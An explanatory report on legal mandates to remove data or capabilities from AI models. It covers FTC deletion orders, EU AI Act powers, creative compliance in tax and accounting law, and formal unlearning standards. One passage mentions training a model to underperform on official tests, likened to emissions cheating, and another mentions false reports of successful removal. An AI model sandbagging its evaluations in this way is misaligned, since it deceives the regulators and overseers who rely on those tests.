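# Capability removal mandates for AI models and how to stop compliance in letter only

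## What capability removal mandates are and where they exist

A capability removal mandate is a law, order or licence condition that requires the developer of an AI model to remove either the influence of particular training data or an ability, such as recognising faces or giving useful help with a weapon. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has been ordering companies to destroy models over their training data since 2019. Mandates to remove dangerous abilities are mostly still an idea, although the European Union now has powers that come close.

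The basic difficulty is that a model keeps its capabilities after its training data is deleted, and an inspector learns nothing about the model by checking that the data is gone. Everalbum, which ran a photo app called Ever, used its users' pictures to develop face recognition software. The FTC considered that the company had collected the data improperly, and the two sides settled in 2021. The FTC therefore made Everalbum delete the face recognition models as well as the photos.

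### How training leaves its mark

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. A modern language model has billions of them. When a user types a question, the computer combines the words with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and an answer comes out. At the start of training the weights are random and the answers are nonsense. The computer then takes an example from the training data, measures how far the model's output is from the right one, works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves each weight a little that way:

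new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the error at the old weight)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The procedure is repeated for each example in an enormous collection of text or images. Developers often then fine-tune the model, using the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples, to give it a style or a speciality.

Each example in this procedure slightly changes a great many weights rather than being stored in one particular place. The size of each change depends on the changes before it, so an example's effect can't be removed by simply subtracting the change it originally made. Suppose a toy model has one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the value of each example. Example A has the value 10, so the weight moves to 5. Example B has the value 2, so the weight then moves to 3.5. Without A, the weight would have gone from 0 to 1. Subtracting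 A's original change of 5 from the final weight gives −1.5, which is 2.5 away from 1, the same distance as if nothing had been subtracted.

A's training influence is the lasting difference it made, which was 2.5. Calculating it requires knowing everything that happened after A. This is easy arithmetic with two examples but infeasible with billions of weights, so the dependable method is to train again from the beginning without A. This produces a reference model but takes a whole new training run. Machine unlearning is the search for a way to change the finished model, with less computation, so that it ends up close to the reference model.

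Courts and regulators face a dilemma when they order a company to remove data from a trained model, as described by Kawrani and Joshi, two law students writing for the Tech Law Forum at NALSAR, an Indian law university. Complying may in practice mean rebuilding the model. If the company deletes only the source files, the data's influence stays in the weights and compliance is "merely symbolic".

Skills are harder still. Records can at least be listed, but a skill comes from countless records, most of them harmless on their own. A model trained on one app's photos learns not only those faces but also how faces in general vary with age, angle and light, and it can apply that to people who have never used the app. A general skill like this, which extends beyond the examples it was learned from, is a derived capability. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) also point out in *Bridge the Gaps between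 Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* that a developer could remove the molecular structure of a biological weapon from the data and still have a model that assembles dangerous answers from the remaining data.

### Three things a mandate can target

A mandate can apply to the data a developer stores, to the model, or to what the model can do or will output. In practice, a developer can satisfy one kind of mandate without satisfying the others, and much confusion about "deletion" comes from treating them as the same.

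The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by authors, covers stored data but not the trained models. As Kawrani and Joshi describe it, the AI company Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay at least $1.5 billion and to delete, within thirty days of a final ruling, the pirated book files it had downloaded from two online "shadow libraries". The authors had alleged more than seven million pirated copies.

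An order to delete a model removes all the influence of its training along with the weights, so nobody has to find where that influence sits. The developer also loses every harmless capability the model had, which makes deletion a blunt and expensive remedy.

Orders about abilities or outputs don't require deleting the model. Their wording matters a great deal because a model may lack an ability, or may have it and not show it. Blocking forbidden answers with a filter between the model and its users, which leaves the weights unchanged, is called suppression. Marino and colleagues distinguish this from unlearning, a term they reserve for methods that change the model's weights. The distinction is imprecise, since fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests also changes its weights and can leave the underlying ability in place.

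### The American deletion orders

The FTC's remedy is called algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for making a wrongdoer hand over ill-gotten gains. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes then commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter's reason for it, which was that companies that collect data illegally should not "profit from either the data or any algorithm developed using it". The concern is therefore unjust gain rather than dangerous software, and Everalbum could have lawfully built the same product from photos it had permission to use. A mandate to remove weapons knowledge would address the danger of the capability itself, so obtaining the data lawfully would not resolve the concern.

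The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* traces the FTC's use of algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC first used this remedy in its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, and next against Everalbum. It then used it against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its programme Kurbo, for the first time under COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy.

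The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to "delete or destroy" all "Affected Work Product". It defines this as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" that the company had collected from users of the Ever app. Separate clauses covered the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and face embeddings, the strings of numbers that software computes from a picture of a face.

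The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica uses a different formula. So does the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* that the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania issued against Rite Aid in February 2024, after the FTC accused the pharmacy chain of using face recognition unfairly in its shops.

| Order | What the company had to delete | Deadline | Who certified it |
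|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Data collected through its Facebook app, and anything the company had made even partly from that data, algorithms and equations included | 10 days after the order took effect | The company, in a sworn statement within 30 days |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos and videos from deactivated accounts; face embeddings made without consent; Affected Work Product | 30 days for the photos and videos, 90 days for the rest | The company, in sworn statements |
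| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | Models or algorithms developed in whole or in part with personal information from children who used Kurbo | 90 days | The company, in a sworn statement |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Photos and videos from its face recognition systems, and data, models or algorithms derived from them in whole or in part | 45 days | The company, in a sworn statement |

All four orders use the phrase "in whole or in part", and none sets a minimum. Read literally, they require deleting a model if even one of its ten million training photos was unlawful. The orders use different verbs, though, covering work product that "originated" from data, models "developed" using it, or models "derived" from it. These verbs have similar meanings in ordinary English, but they could lead to different answers about whether an order covers a later model that learned from the deleted model's outputs. Cambridge Analytica's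 order has the widest language because it also permanently bars the company from "receiving any benefit from" the data or anything that originated in it.

Two of the orders also cover data the companies had already shared. Cambridge Analytica had to give the FTC a sworn list of everyone it had shared the information with. Rite Aid had sixty days to identify outside recipients other than government bodies, instruct them to delete the images and any models derived from them, demand written confirmation, and send the replies to the FTC. It also had to stop using face recognition in its shops for five years. That ban applies regardless of the data used, so it would cover even a new system trained on lawful pictures.

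In every case the company certifies its own compliance. The threat of prosecution for perjury is a real deterrent to signing a false statement. The FTC can also demand records from Everalbum, interview willing staff, and have its own people pose as customers. But the order does not provide for a technical test or an outside examiner. That may be tolerable when a whole model must be destroyed, since the signatory knows whether the files are still there. It would be harder to accept for a sworn statement that a model has lost an ability, because the signatory might not know whether it has.

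The agency has since become less enthusiastic about the remedy. At a privacy conference on 30 March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he added that all options were still open and that a remedy has to solve the actual problem (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The same day, the FTC released a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group that required neither deletion nor payment. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data also did not require deletion. Such requirements were common under the previous chair, Lina Khan.

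The Rytr case is better evidence of a change in policy than one commissioner's conference remark or the two settlements, which may simply have been cases where deletion did not fit. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company, less than two years after issuing it. The agency said that the original complaint was legally deficient and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. According to Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026), this was the first result of a White House instruction to review all of the agency's final orders and seek changes to any that burden AI innovation too heavily. That review includes the deletion orders, so Everalbum's, which has a twenty-year term, could also be changed or set aside early.

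The FTC may even discourage developers from changing model outputs to comply with state law. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* covers a policy statement that the agency proposed in July 2026. The statement warns companies that they risk deceiving consumers and facing federal enforcement if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. If the FTC adopts it, the policy could conflict with state duties to change what a model outputs.

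### European powers over data and models

In the European Union, the power to order deletion comes from data protection law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed AI models in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. Under paragraph 114, as quoted by Kawrani and Joshi, authorities may order a developer to delete unlawfully processed data and, where partial deletion is not feasible, may go as far as "the erasure of the whole dataset" used to develop the model "and/or the AI model itself". The opinion reaches about as far as the FTC orders do, but it is guidance on what authorities can order, not an order against anyone. Kawrani and Joshi object that it widens the scope of erasure without settling how anyone would carry it out or check it, since no accepted standard exists for deciding whether a model has unlearned enough.

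The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates models based on the risks they pose. The powers to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission may ask a provider to do: take measures to comply with the Act's ordinary duties; take "mitigation measures" where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"; or restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A recital in the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, adds that the EU's AI Office should be able to bring in independent experts for its evaluations. None of the FTC's four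 orders has a comparable provision.

This is only potentially a removal power. "Mitigation measures" could include unlearning, but they could equally be a filter, tighter access controls, or fine-tuning the model to refuse, and the article doesn't require the Commission to ask for any particular one. Withdrawal and recall only affect whether a model is on the market, so a provider can take it off sale and keep the weights on its own servers with every ability intact. If the Commission ever asked a provider to remove a specific ability from a model's weights, the provider might dispute whether the article allows that request.

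Marino and colleagues went through the Act in 2025, before these powers took effect, looking for places where unlearning would help a provider comply. They found six:

- improving accuracy
- reducing bias
- resisting attacks that extract confidential training data
- undoing data poisoning, where an attacker plants harmful examples in the training set
- curbing other dangerous outputs
- helping with copyright

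Few items on the list have removal as their actual goal. A medical system, for example, has to be accurate enough, and if unlearning some mislabelled scans achieves that, nobody needs proof that the scans left no trace. Similarly, the test for bias is how the model treats different groups, and unlearning cannot supply missing data. For poisoning, the paper concludes that current methods mostly fail.

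Preventing dangerous outputs is the most important use of capability removal here, but its prospects are poor. The developer first needs a forget set, a precise list of the training data whose influence should be removed. For something like knowledge of chemical weapons, it is not obvious what belongs on the list. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, so removing facts that could help a poisoner also makes the model less useful to a toxicologist.

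Marino and colleagues also found that the Act leaves unclear how its rules on training data apply to the trained model. On their reading, a developer who trains on works whose owners have opted out breaks the rules at the moment of training, and unlearning the works later does not cure the breach. They likewise read the Act's data-quality rules for high-risk systems as duties about the dataset, and they leave it to lawmakers or courts to decide whether a provider who repairs a bad dataset must also clean the models already trained on it. They sensibly ask lawmakers to clarify such points and to endorse unlearning explicitly as a means of compliance, which shows how far the Act is from requiring it.

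### The ban on "nudification"

The closest thing in force to a ban on an AI ability is the EU's new rule on "nudification" systems, which make sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. The rule also covers child sexual abuse material. It is part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission had not proposed the rule. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and the Parliament added it during the negotiations in 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as its start date.

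Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the provision on intimate images, which prohibits anyone from marketing, deploying or using AI that "generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Read alone, this wording could be taken to ban any system able to produce such material. That would include almost any capable image generator, because a model that can draw people and bodies has most of the ability it needs.

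The ban covers only systems intended for making such material and systems whose providers have not taken proper precautions even though such output is foreseeable and reproducible. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the precautions as "reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards", and another law firm, Paul, Weiss, calls them "reasonable and adequate safety measures". Both firms describe a duty to prevent such output, and neither mentions removing the capability. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of what a provider can do, and both suppress the capability without removing it. A general image model can therefore keep its full ability to undress people and still be lawful if its safeguards are good enough.

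For this harm, that may be a reasonable choice, because the image is what hurts the victim and a safeguard that reliably blocks it protects them. It works less well once someone has the weights and can run the model without the safeguards. It is also not yet settled how much the ban will require. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a machine-written Swedish news item that links to the Commission's own notices, reports that a consultation on draft guidelines runs until 8 January 2027. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU on 3 December, one day into the ban. That is too early to judge the law, but these sites exist for the prohibited purpose, so their operators did not need guidelines to know that the ban applies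 to them.

### The mandate that does not exist yet

None of these laws and orders requires a developer to make a model unlearn a hazardous ability while keeping the rest of the model, though such a duty could exist in an unpublished licence condition or a private undertaking to a regulator. Individual American cases have required the destruction of data and whole models, European authorities can order the same, and EU rules require risk mitigation, safeguards or withdrawal from the market. The Commission's guidelines on nudification are still a draft, and so far only three computer scientists' suggestion would give unlearning explicit legal backing.

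An order to remove one capability, such as helping with biological weapons, while letting the developer keep selling the model is therefore hypothetical. Everalbum could earn nothing more from the models the FTC ordered it to delete, but a developer under a removal order would still have a product to sell, and that product would be worth more the less the developer removed.

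## How firms obey the words of a law and defeat its purpose

The developer has an incentive to remove as little as possible. Businesses have long had the same kind of incentive when paying tax and publishing accounts, and many have found ways to fit the words of a law while defeating its purpose. Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law at Oxford, calls this creative compliance in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), which is based on long interviews with lawyers, accountants, business people and regulators in Britain and Australia.

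### Four responses to a law

McBarnet distinguishes four responses to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly (committed compliance), and some complain but pay anyway (capitulative compliance). Others invent expenses or carry undeclared cash abroad (non-compliance). People who can afford good lawyers can also use creative compliance, in which they rework the legal form of what they do until the tax no longer seems to apply.

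A tax office collects money from people who comply grudgingly as well as from those who comply willingly. Creative compliers are harder to deal with because they claim to have obeyed the law already, and they have documents and a barrister's opinion to support the claim. An agency that prefers persuasion to punishment gains nothing by urging them to comply, and it can't punish them until it has won the argument about what the law means.

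A firm's claim that its scheme is "perfectly legal" remains untested until a court rules on it. Many schemes succeed because nobody contests them. Even when a scheme fails in court, its users usually escape the penalties and disgrace of fraud, because they argued about the law rather than simply ignoring it. McBarnet has called this "fraud insurance".

A firm's lawyers look for gaps, exemptions and precise definitions. A gap is something the drafters never thought to cover. When the British government proposed charging value added tax on household fuel, some institutions, including student residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but left them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax as any business could, and sold the institution untaxed hot water. An exemption covers an activity that lawmakers have chosen to leave alone, and the firm changes its own activity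 until it qualifies.

Precise definitions are often the most useful to firms avoiding a law, because they show exactly what the law doesn't cover. British employers and employees pay national insurance, a charge on wages. Financial firms began paying part of their salaries in shares, which were not subject to the charge and could be sold at once. The government extended the charge to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". The firms switched to fine wine, which also had a clear value and was easy to sell, but was not traded on a recognised exchange.

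Every statute has gaps, but most people never look for them. On McBarnet's account, creative compliance needs both a text that can be exploited and an attitude that treats law as "a material to be worked on", with no authority beyond its words. *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (McBarnet, 2010) quotes bankers' lawyers who described this attitude openly in interviews from before the 2008 financial crisis. One said that if a law is inconvenient to a deal, "the lawyer must get round it". Another listed "natural justice principles" among the things that got in the way.

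Interviews like these are good evidence of how practitioners think but weaker evidence of how many firms behave this way, and better figures may not exist. *Off-Balance Sheet Financing*, an Australian law journal article on keeping debts out of published accounts, presents its list of techniques as speculation, because firms that hide their debts successfully don't reveal it. A firm's attitude is also hard to see from outside, but a regulator can ask whether the arrangement would make sense if the law did not exist. Selling a boiler and leaving it in the basement, for example, would make little sense without the law.

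### The orphan subsidiary

The best worked example comes from company accounts. A British parent company must publish group accounts, which combine its own profits, losses, assets and debts with those of its subsidiaries. These accounts are meant to show shareholders and lenders everything the company controls, including the parts that are doing badly.

Under the *Companies Act 1985*, company B was a subsidiary of company A "if (but only if)" it met one of two tests, leaving aside subsidiaries of subsidiaries. Under the ownership test, A held more than half of B's equity share capital by nominal value. Under the board test, A was a shareholder in B and could, without anyone else's consent, appoint or remove the holders of a majority of the directorships. Because of the words "but only if", B was not a subsidiary if A controlled it by some other means, even if that control was complete.

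Lawyers found other means. In one of the simplest that McBarnet describes, B issued two types of share in equal amounts. A took the ordinary shares and A's bank took the preference shares, so A held exactly half of the capital and escaped the ownership test. A and the bank each appointed half of the directors, so A did not control a majority of the directorships and escaped the board test too. But each of A's directors had two votes and each of the bank's had one. On a board of six, A's directors would therefore outvote the bank's by six to three.

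People called such a company an orphan subsidiary. Suppose A owed £50 million and had its orphan borrow £200 million to buy a risky business. The group accounts showed debts of £50 million rather than £250 million, because the orphan did not count as a subsidiary. Investors, lenders and whoever set the directors' bonuses used the lower figure. Well-known companies routinely used this device in the 1980s.

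An earlier prosecution had made it easier to defend leaving orphans out of group accounts. In the Argyll case of 1981, prosecutors won against directors who had included in their group accounts a company they had not yet fully acquired. The directors had argued that they controlled the company in substance and that including it gave a truer picture. After the case, the Department of Trade issued a statement stressing that companies must stick to the legal definitions. Advisers could then tell clients that the law required directors to leave an orphan out.

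Parliament broadened the definition in the *Companies Act 1989*, which kept some precise tests and added a catch-all. B was now also A's subsidiary if A had a "participating interest" in it and "actually exercises a dominant influence over it", or managed the two companies as one. Lawmakers deliberately left the phrase about actual influence undefined so that lawyers would not have another precise test to work around. Schedule 9 also closed the specific loophole by changing the board test to count directors' votes instead of their seats, so that six votes out of nine counted as a majority.

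The next device was the "deadlocked joint venture". Two companies each took half of a new business and claimed that neither controlled it, so its debts appeared in neither company's group accounts. Herbert-Smith had anticipated this about eighteen months after the Act passed. *Property and the 1989 Act* advised property developers that a 50/50 venture requiring unanimous consent for every decision could stay off both balance sheets, but added that it was hard to see how anyone would run it.

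That practical objection suggests that the 1989 reform achieved more than McBarnet's account of the sequel implies. Firms could still escape the new definition, but those that used a genuine deadlock had to give up the power to decide, whereas the owner of an orphan had given up nothing. A firm that only pretended to be deadlocked could still be caught if somebody was willing to examine who was really making the decisions. In Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament, a minister says that the new definition had brought some hidden schemes back onto balance sheets. The minister was defending the government's own Act and gave no numbers, but the answer fits the property lawyers' reaction.

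Lawmakers have since tightened the wording again. The Companies Act 2006 no longer requires A to have a participating interest. It is now enough that A "has the power to exercise" dominant influence or control, which covers a parent that deliberately leaves that power unused. Two partners with real vetoes still seem to fall outside this wording, because a veto is only a power to block decisions.

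### Evasion, honest failure and "avoision"

Evasion depends on hiding or falsifying facts. A developer who swears that it has deleted a model but keeps a copy on another server is an evader. A creative complier's documents are genuine and accurate, and the dispute is over their legal effect. In practice, a firm can do both. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, committed fraud, but it also misled investors with legal devices that were standard in business. McBarnet (2006), in *After Enron will 'Whiter than White Collar Crime' Still Wash?*, suggests that the prosecutions may have missed an opportunity because they never directly challenged the creative compliance.

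The four responses are all deliberate choices, so they don't include honest failure. A developer may try in good faith to remove an ability and wrongly believe that it has succeeded. The public is then exposed to the same model as if the developer had evaded the law on purpose. An inspector can't distinguish the two cases by examining the model alone, and also needs to know what the developer tried, knew and reported.

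"Avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, is a label for conduct near the border between them. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply it to the EU's AI Act. They count conduct as avoision if it meets three criteria:

1. It complies with the letter of the Act.
2. It runs contrary to the Act's intent in some way.
3. It makes economic sense, for instance because it lowers the cost of compliance.

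Firms have a financial motive to comply in letter only. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs, while open defiance risks the Act's heavy fines. A firm that satisfies the letter cheaply avoids both the high costs and the fines. Yew and colleagues sort the strategies for doing this into three tiers by how much of the Act the firm escapes.

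| Tier | What the firm wants | A possible case under the AI Act | The analogy offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | To stay outside the Act altogether | Placing a person between the model and the decision, then arguing that the system has no real autonomy | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, which took them outside EU rules on genetic modification |
| Exemptions | To fit an exception to some or all of the duties | Organising commercial work as scientific research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption |
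| Categories | To carry lighter duties | Keeping a model below the amount of training computation that marks it as a systemic risk | Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that it counted as a light truck under US environmental rules |

Most of the middle column is hypothesis. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little documented avoision under the Act. The Act was new when they wrote, and no court had interpreted it. The whaling and light-truck cases are evidence that organisations exploit this kind of wording when they gain from it, but not that AI developers are doing so or that a court would let them. Some of the precedents in the paper are failed attempts. Google, for example, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not cover processing on its remote servers, and the court refused to dismiss the case.

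The requirement that a strategy comply with the letter of the law is also harder to apply than it looks. One strategy on their list is to train a model to underperform on official tests, which they compare to the devices Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to crimes over those devices in the United States. If the comparison holds, the strategy is evasion and doesn't belong on the list.

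Avoision and creative compliance overlap heavily, but they differ over motive. The economic criterion for avoision requires only that the conduct benefit the firm. A developer that trains a small model because small models are cheap to run could meet all three avoision criteria without having considered the AI Act. Under McBarnet's definition, that developer has not engaged in creative compliance, because it did not try to manipulate the law. The avoision criteria are probably more useful for finding weak points in a draft, since a loophole does damage whatever the motive, but they are too broad for deciding whom to blame.

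### Whether it is wrong

The classic defence of this practice comes from *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster* (1935), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The Duke had signed deeds promising some of his employees a weekly sum for up to seven years, whether or not they worked for him. Frank Allman, a gardener, got 38 shillings a week. The Duke's solicitors wrote to Allman that he could still claim full wages on top, but that they expected him to accept only enough to bring the total up to his old pay. If his old wage was 60 shillings, the figure one judge used as an illustration, he now received 38 under the deed and 22 as wages. Allman's total pay was unchanged, but the Duke could now deduct the 38 shillings from his income when calculating surtax, an extra tax on high incomes, because payments under a deed were deductible and wages were not.

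Four of the five judges found for the Duke on Allman's deed. Lord Tomlin wrote that "every man is entitled if he can to order his affairs" so as to pay less tax. He thought that taxing the "substance" of an arrangement would replace law with the "crooked cord of discretion". Lord Russell held that a person could be taxed only under the plain words of a statute, whatever its spirit. Lord Atkin also accepted that rich and poor alike may arrange their money to pay the least tax. He dissented because he read the solicitors' letter as a contract under which Allman would go on working for his old wage.

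The Duke had also taken a real risk, as Lord Macmillan pointed out, because any of these employees could have left for another job and kept collecting the money. The judges distinguished this arrangement from documents that nobody means to act on and that merely hide a different transaction. British courts later became more willing to look at a tax scheme as a whole, beginning with the Ramsay case in the 1980s, but the worry behind the Westminster decision remains. People need to know what the law requires before they act, and an official's idea of its purpose is a poor guide. The Argyll directors lost in court because they followed what they took to be the substance of the accounting rules.

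A law's purpose may also be a bargain between people who wanted different things. While Parliament was debating the 1989 definition of a subsidiary, the Law Society and the British Bankers' Association objected that banks might have to include bodies that did not belong in their accounts. The government changed an exemption to satisfy them, and the minister assured Parliament that this would not open a loophole (Hansard, 1989). A bank that later relied on the exemption could fairly say it was using what Parliament had given it. The AI Act combines different aims on a larger scale, since it is meant both to protect people and to promote innovation. A firm that organises its work as research may frustrate one aim while serving the other. Yew and colleagues concede that loopholes sometimes produce innovation that benefits society.

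The democratic objection to this kind of compliance is that a private party with good lawyers can escape what elected lawmakers decided while everyone else remains bound. The public objected to the fuel tax, for example, because it would hurt the old and the poor, but those who escaped it were institutions with advisers and a boiler to sell. McBarnet wants businesses and their lawyers to treat law as legitimate policy and to measure their compliance by the policy as well as the words, though she grants that this is "problematic in many ways". Critics of broad anti-avoidance powers have called them uncertain, retrospective and open to arbitrary use. Those objections are fair, but it is odd for firms to raise them when their own treatment of precise rules is why people want broad ones.

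The Westminster argument is strongest when a law's purpose doesn't show how far the law should reach. Surtax was meant to raise money, but that purpose can't determine how much a particular duke should have paid. The argument is much weaker for the orphan subsidiary, because everyone knew what group accounts were for, and a board on which one side has double votes has no obvious use except to keep control while appearing not to have it. An order to remove a dangerous ability would be more like the accounting case, since its main purpose would be plain. It would still contain a compromise, because a regulator who lets the developer keep the model evidently wants the useful parts to survive.

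### A developer who cannot remove the capability

Suppose a regulator orders a developer to remove from a model any ability to give useful help with a biological weapon. The engineers try every known method, and each time a little more training brings the ability back. The developer reports this to the regulator.

On the Westminster view, whether the developer has complied depends on the wording of the order. If the order requires removal, the developer has broken it, and being candid does not excuse that. Lord Russell quoted an older judgment under which a person within the letter of a tax law must pay "however great the hardship". If the order requires only reasonable efforts at removal, the developer has fully complied and may go on selling a model that can still do what the regulator feared.

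Judged by the order's purpose, this developer is plainly not a creative complier, because it has reworked nothing and has left the regulator free to decide what to do. But the danger remains, and the developer knows one method that works, which is to withdraw and delete the model. It "cannot remove" the capability only in the sense that it cannot do so and keep the rest of the model. Whether it must give up the whole model depends on which half of the compromise matters more, and nobody can settle that by appealing to purpose unless the regulator decided it in advance. Until the question is settled, the developer can at least stop supplying the model. Continuing to sell it would be hard to defend as respect for the order's purpose.

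A developer that truthfully reported its model still had the banned capability would give the regulator evidence of its own breach. A competitor with an equally dangerous model might instead choose a reading of "remove" that its model already satisfies, and report success. It would appear compliant and keep its sales until somebody contested that reading.

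## What it means to remove a capability from a model

"Remove" can be read in at least three ways, and a developer could choose the most convenient one. Under an output standard, the model must score badly on a test of the forbidden ability. Under a retraining standard, it must be close to a model trained without certain data. Under a recovery standard, the ability must stay low even after people try to restore it. A model can pass the output standard and fail the other two, and it can fail the output standard even if the developer has completely removed the influence of the data.

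### A limit on a test score

The output standard is the easiest to write down:

score on the forbidden task ≤ L

L is the limit in the order. On a test with four answer choices per question, a model that knows nothing and guesses will score about 25%, so a regulator would probably set L slightly above that.

To measure whether dangerous knowledge has been removed from a model, researchers usually give it the WMDP test, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber risks, before and after applying the removal method (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*).

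An outsider can run such a test cheaply, without seeing the weights or the training data. But a low score can mean that the model lost the knowledge, that it learned to refuse, or that a filter blocked its answer. Bogen and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions don't test open-ended conversation, in which a user can supply a missing fact and let the model reason from there.

### Closeness to a model that never saw the data

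The retraining standard compares the treated model with a reference model trained on D∖F, the full training data D without the forget set F.

Training involves chance, though. The computer usually takes the examples in random order, and Bogen and colleagues note that two models trained on the same data may answer the same prompt quite differently. Retraining can therefore produce a range of reference models, some more likely than others. In the toy model, the single weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example. Suppose two examples remain after deletion, with the values 2 and 4. The weight ends at 2.5 if the 2 comes first and at 2 if the 4 comes first, and each order is equally likely.

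Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as a perfect match with that range:

𝓛(Θ′) = 𝓛(Θ_R)

Θ′ is the model trained on D and then treated, and Θ_R is the model trained on D∖F. The symbol 𝓛 stands for a distribution, meaning all the models that could result and the probability of each. In the toy case, an exact method must also give 2.5 half the time and 2 half the time, so a method that always gave 2.5 would fail. The equation must hold for every possible D and F. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, stress that this requires equal distributions, "not agreement on a finite prompt set". Passing any number of test questions therefore can't prove that the equation holds.

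Developers can rarely achieve exact unlearning with a large model, so most researchers accept an approximate version:

Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ t

Dist measures the distance between the two distributions, and t is the largest distance allowed. Yoon and colleagues accept several measures, including ones that compare the models' behaviour instead of their weights. The choice matters a great deal for a legal duty, because two models can look close when the measure covers only their answers to certain prompts and far apart when it covers all their weights.

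The best-known version borrows its measure from differential privacy, a method of limiting how much a published result reveals about any one person. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) names Guo and colleagues (2020) among the first to apply it to unlearning. It has two conditions:

Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] + δ

Pr means "the probability that", and ∈ means "is in". S is any set of possible models, such as all those that answer a particular question correctly, and the conditions must hold for every S. e is about 2.718. ε (epsilon) is zero or more and limits the ratio between the two probabilities. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) explains as permission to break the strict ε limit, with a small probability, for certain rare events. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions must be identical, as in exact unlearning.

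Suppose that 20% of retrained models would answer a certain question correctly, and that δ is 0.001. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, and between 18.0% and 22.2% of treated models may answer correctly. If ε is 3, the permitted range is about 1% to 96%. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes e^ε as a bound on how well anyone can distinguish the treated model from a retrained one, and this bound is very loose when ε is 3. A developer who reports "certified unlearning" without giving ε and δ therefore tells a regulator almost nothing about how closely the treated model must match a retrained one.

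Even with good numbers, the certificate depends on a mathematical proof that makes assumptions about how training works. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all of these methods come from work on older systems that sort inputs into fixed categories, and they don't carry over directly to models that generate text or images. For a large language model, the practical course is to compare it with a reference model or a substitute. As substitutes, Yoon and colleagues suggest a smaller-scale retraining study or the last copy the developer saved before adding the forget set.

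The standard also depends on the forget set, because there is no reference model until that set is settled. The set is hard to draw up for a subject such as chemical weapons. Xu and colleagues point out that a fact or capability may come from records nobody has identified, and that a convenient list may omit some of those records.

### Staying low under attempts to restore it

Under the recovery standard, nobody needs to know where the ability came from. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, give a version for models whose weights anyone can download. It has two parts, and the treated model must satisfy both:

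ΔU_retain(θ; θ₀) ≤ ε

max M_f(cast(a(θ))) ≤ τ, for all a in 𝒜(B) and all f in ℱ

- θ₀ is the model's weights before treatment, and θ is its weights afterwards.
- ΔU_retain is how much the treatment damaged the skills that should survive, and ε is the most damage allowed. This ε is unrelated to the one in the retraining standard.
- a is an attempt to restore the ability, such as further training. 𝒜(B) is the set of attempts that fit within a budget B.
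- f is a way of asking, such as an open question or a yes/no question, and ℱ is the set of formats that the testers use.
- "cast" means rounding the weights to the precision at which the released model runs.
- M_f is the score on the forbidden task in format f, and τ (tau) is the highest score allowed.

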